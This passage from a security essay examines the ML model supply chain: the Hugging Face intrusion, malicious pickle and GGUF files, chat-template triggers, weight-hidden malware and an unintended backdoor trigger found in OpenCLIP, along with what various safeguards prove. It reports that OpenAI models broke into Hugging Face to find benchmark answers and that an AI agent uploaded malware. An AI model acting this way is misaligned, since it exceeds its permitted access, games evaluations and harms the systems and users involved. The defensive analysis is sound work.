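The hosting stage was attacked in July 2026, when an intruder broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Fortune (2026) later reported that the intruder was a set of OpenAI's models looking for the answers to a benchmark test. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered public models. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that the intruder may have had the access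 to make an unauthorised release even if none occurred. A user who had recorded a checkpoint's hash before the break-in could check whether that file had changed.

When torchvision checks a downloaded checkpoint, it compares only the first eight digits of the file's SHA-256 hash, which appear in its URL. Eight hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion values, so a forger could find a matching file by trial and error. Comparing all 64 digits would rule this out.

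PyTorch makes the comparison only when it downloads the file. On later runs it loads the copy in the local cache without checking it again, so another program on the same computer could replace that copy unnoticed.

*DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues) and *WBP* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues) also showed that an attacker who shares the user's machine can plant a backdoor in a clean checkpoint by causing hardware faults during fine-tuning.

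### Official weights and third-party uploads

A user who loads a library's official weights picks a network by name, and the library supplies the address, the code and the expected hash. An attacker would have to compromise the library or its host to replace those weights. On a model hub, the user picks an account to download from, and anyone can open an account. A user can't distinguish the two cases by website alone, because timm keeps its official weights on Hugging Face, which also hosts other people's uploads.

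A familiar model name is weak evidence of what a checkpoint contains. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that many uploads on Hugging Face imitated Qwen2, a Chinese language model. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network.

An imitation that contains a working network is harder to spot. Anyone could upload one of Matsuo and Takemoto's backdoored networks as an ordinary ResNet-50, and its test scores would look normal.

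If an upload is supposedly a copy of an official checkpoint, the user can load both and compare them number by number:

$$D = \max_k \left|\theta_k - \theta_k^{\text{official}}\right|$$

The comparison should include the stored batch-normalisation averages. If $D = 0$, the two networks have the same weights, even if converting the file format changed the upload's hash. The comparison doesn't help with a network that somebody trained independently or fine-tuned, because its weights should differ from the official ones.

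### Malicious code in model files

In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 Hugging Face models with harmful code in their files. The "backdoor" in the title is a way into the user's computer, not a hidden rule in a classifier. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the models JFrog flagged were PyTorch models.

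Many PyTorch checkpoints use pickle, a Python file format that can hold instructions as well as data, and loading the file can run those instructions. In one model that JFrog examined, the instructions opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer. The outsider's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and JFrog suspects that researchers or other AI practitioners made the model.

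Hugging Face scans uploads for such code, but in 2025 ReversingLabs found two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged. Both contained damaged pickle files, which made the scanner stop with an error. Python runs a pickle file's instructions one at a time, so loading either file would still run the malicious code before reaching the damage. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and improved the scanner.

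A model file can remain available after being flagged as unsafe. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) examined two files with "lora_weights" in their names. When PyTorch loaded them, they ran commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had marked the model as unsafe but had not taken it down when Ali reported it in May.

Malicious code can also be outside the weights file. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an AI agent uploaded a supposed language model whose configuration file pointed to malicious Python code. A later upload from the same account had no weights at all. On the same day, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved. In June, *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) had reported another flaw that let malicious models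 run code.

In a much broader search at the end of November, Düzgün (2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads between them. All five used GGUF, a file format for language models that people run on their own computers.

In two of these models, the uploader had added a remote-control program for Windows after the weights, where loading software never reads. The uploader later changed the chat template, a small program that prepares text for the model. The new template made the model output a request for users to run a command that would unpack and start the hidden program.

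A second uploader's chat templates inserted false instructions, which the user could not see, when a trigger phrase appeared. This works much like a backdoor, but the rule is in the template, where anyone can read it, and the attack does not need altered weights. Image classifiers such as ResNet-18 have no chat template to exploit.

Düzgün also mentions EvilModel, a 2021 laboratory demonstration that hid malware in the lowest-order bits of a network's weights. Replacing the lowest byte of a standard 32-bit weight changes its value by at most about 0.003%, and ResNet-18 can hold about 11.7 megabytes of hidden data in these bytes alone. The altered weights only store the malware, which does nothing until another program extracts it. A trigger in a picture cannot start it.

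### A birthday-cake trigger in OpenCLIP

Huang and colleagues found their unintentional trigger while testing a way to detect poisoned pictures in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures. They trained a CLIP network on the 2.3 million pictures they could still obtain, then searched for pictures whose features were unusually far from their neighbours.

Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from the features of picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour in a random batch of data. Huang and colleagues used $k = 16$ and compared this distance with the same distance for each of the $k$ neighbours $o$:

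$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o}\left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\lambda_o}$$

The exponent $\lambda_o$ estimates how many dimensions the data has around $o$. A score above 1 suggests that $q$ lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do. Pictures with the same trigger have similar features, far from those of ordinary pictures. If triggered pictures make up 0.03% of the data, a batch of 2,048 usually contains at most one. All of that picture's neighbours in the batch are then distant, so its score is high.

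Huang and colleagues inspected the highest-scoring pictures by hand and found that some were placeholders for deleted images. Others were similar pictures that shared a caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. These appeared 798 times, making up roughly 0.03% of the collection, which is three times the share that was enough to plant a patch trigger deliberately.

To find out whether networks had learned the cakes as a trigger, Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse to search for a pattern that would give any picture nearly the same features as the cake caption. The pattern had an ASR of 92.38% on ImageNet test images in their own network. A second pattern had an ASR of 98.92% in a ResNet-50 from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and publishes CLIP networks. ImageNet has no birthday-cake class, so images already in the target class cannot have inflated these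 figures.

A search like this can also find patterns that mislead a network that has no backdoor. As a control, Huang and colleagues ran the search twice with "a photo of great white shark" as the target caption. The resulting patterns had attack success rates of only 45.37% and 13.09%.

But the comparison favours the cakes. The cake search started from an actual cake picture that covered the whole image, which probably matched its caption already, and then tried to shrink the covered area. The shark searches started from random pixels. A cake pattern that still covers most of the image would be weak evidence of a backdoor, because the network would be recognising a cake. A small pattern would be much stronger evidence, but the ASR does not distinguish between the two.

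A fairer control would start from a shark photograph. An even better test would be to train the same network without the 798 cake pictures and try the original pattern on it. If the ASR fell sharply, the cake pictures would almost certainly be the reason the pattern worked.

The connection with OpenCLIP is also indirect, because the 798 pictures are from CC3M and OpenCLIP's network was trained on CC12M, a larger collection. The CC3M count does not show how many cakes were in CC12M. Huang and colleagues also did not fine-tune the network for a new task, so their result is not evidence about persistence.

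The finding still makes it plausible that an honest provider could publish a network with a trigger that neither the provider nor its users know about. Repeated pictures with the same caption could have the same effect as deliberate poisoning.

Filtering the training data might prevent this. Huang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of pictures from deliberately poisoned versions of CC3M and trained new networks on the rest. For most triggers, the ASR fell below 1%. With the patch trigger, filtering did not lower linear-probing accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 75.0% before and 75.5% after. But the filter requires the training data, and a person who downloads a checkpoint usually has only the weights.

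### Why the lack of a known case proves little

None of these incidents involved a deliberate ImageNet backdoor, but this is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists. Investigators found the malicious models by looking for program code, suspicious templates and network connections, which scanners can recognise in a file. A backdoor in the weights consists of ordinary numbers and needs none of these. Detectors that inspect weights missed some backdoors even in experiments where researchers had planted them.

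Suppose a checkpoint has a backdoor with probability $p$, and that someone would have discovered and reported it with probability $r$. If there is no report, and no false alarms, the probability of a backdoor becomes

$$p' = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}$$

With an assumed $p$ of 1% and $r$ of 10%, the lack of a report lowers the probability only to 0.90%. Even if people discovered half of all such backdoors, it would be 0.50%. Nobody has a good estimate of $p$ or $r$, but $r$ is probably low for a backdoor whose trigger only the attacker knows.

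Weight backdoors may also be rare because attackers have easier options. Malicious code in a checkpoint can steal passwords as soon as the user loads the file. To benefit from a backdoor in an image classifier, the attacker has to wait for someone to deploy the classifier and then give it images that contain the trigger. That effort makes more sense against a particular target, such as a system that checks faces, than against whoever downloads the file.

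### What each safeguard establishes

A matching hash shows that the user has the same file the publisher hashed, but not that the model is free of a backdoor. In the GGUF attack, a user who had recorded the first file's hash could have noticed when the uploader changed the template. But the first file already contained the Windows program, and its hash would have matched. The source of the hash also matters, because anyone who can replace a file on a web page can often replace the hash beside it.

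Weights-only formats prevent a file from running code when the user loads it. Hugging Face's Safetensors format stores arrays of numbers and a description of them. Its loader also rejects any file with extra bytes at the end, as Düzgün points out, so the GGUF trick would fail. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loading function has accepted only a restricted set of pickle contents by default.

These formats do not protect against a backdoor in the weights or against malicious Python code that the user runs from the same repository.

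Converting an old checkpoint to a safer format adds another point where someone could tamper with it. The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could take over Hugging Face's conversion service and hijack the models users submitted. This was a demonstration, not a known attack on users.

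A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a project that signs all of a model's files with one signature, so changing a configuration file would invalidate it.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved those exact files, but not that this person was honest or had obtained the key legitimately. A provider who unknowingly trained on poisoned images would sign the result in good faith.

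Training records cover the stages before the hash. A useful record identifies the exact dataset, code, settings and any earlier checkpoint the provider started from. It can help investigators even if the provider noticed nothing wrong. For example, Huang and colleagues could look for the cause of the cake trigger because CC3M is public.

Such a record is still only the provider's account. Repeating the training is an imperfect check, because random choices and small rounding differences usually lead to different weights even when the record is accurate. An investigator would therefore have to compare how the original and retrained networks behave.

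Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes two ordinary software-security tools, lists of software components and automatic code analysis, as poorly suited to finding backdoors in models. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers both poisoned data and direct tampering with models. It gives developers a common vocabulary and surveys possible defences, but it does not provide a test that can certify a checkpoint as free of backdoors.
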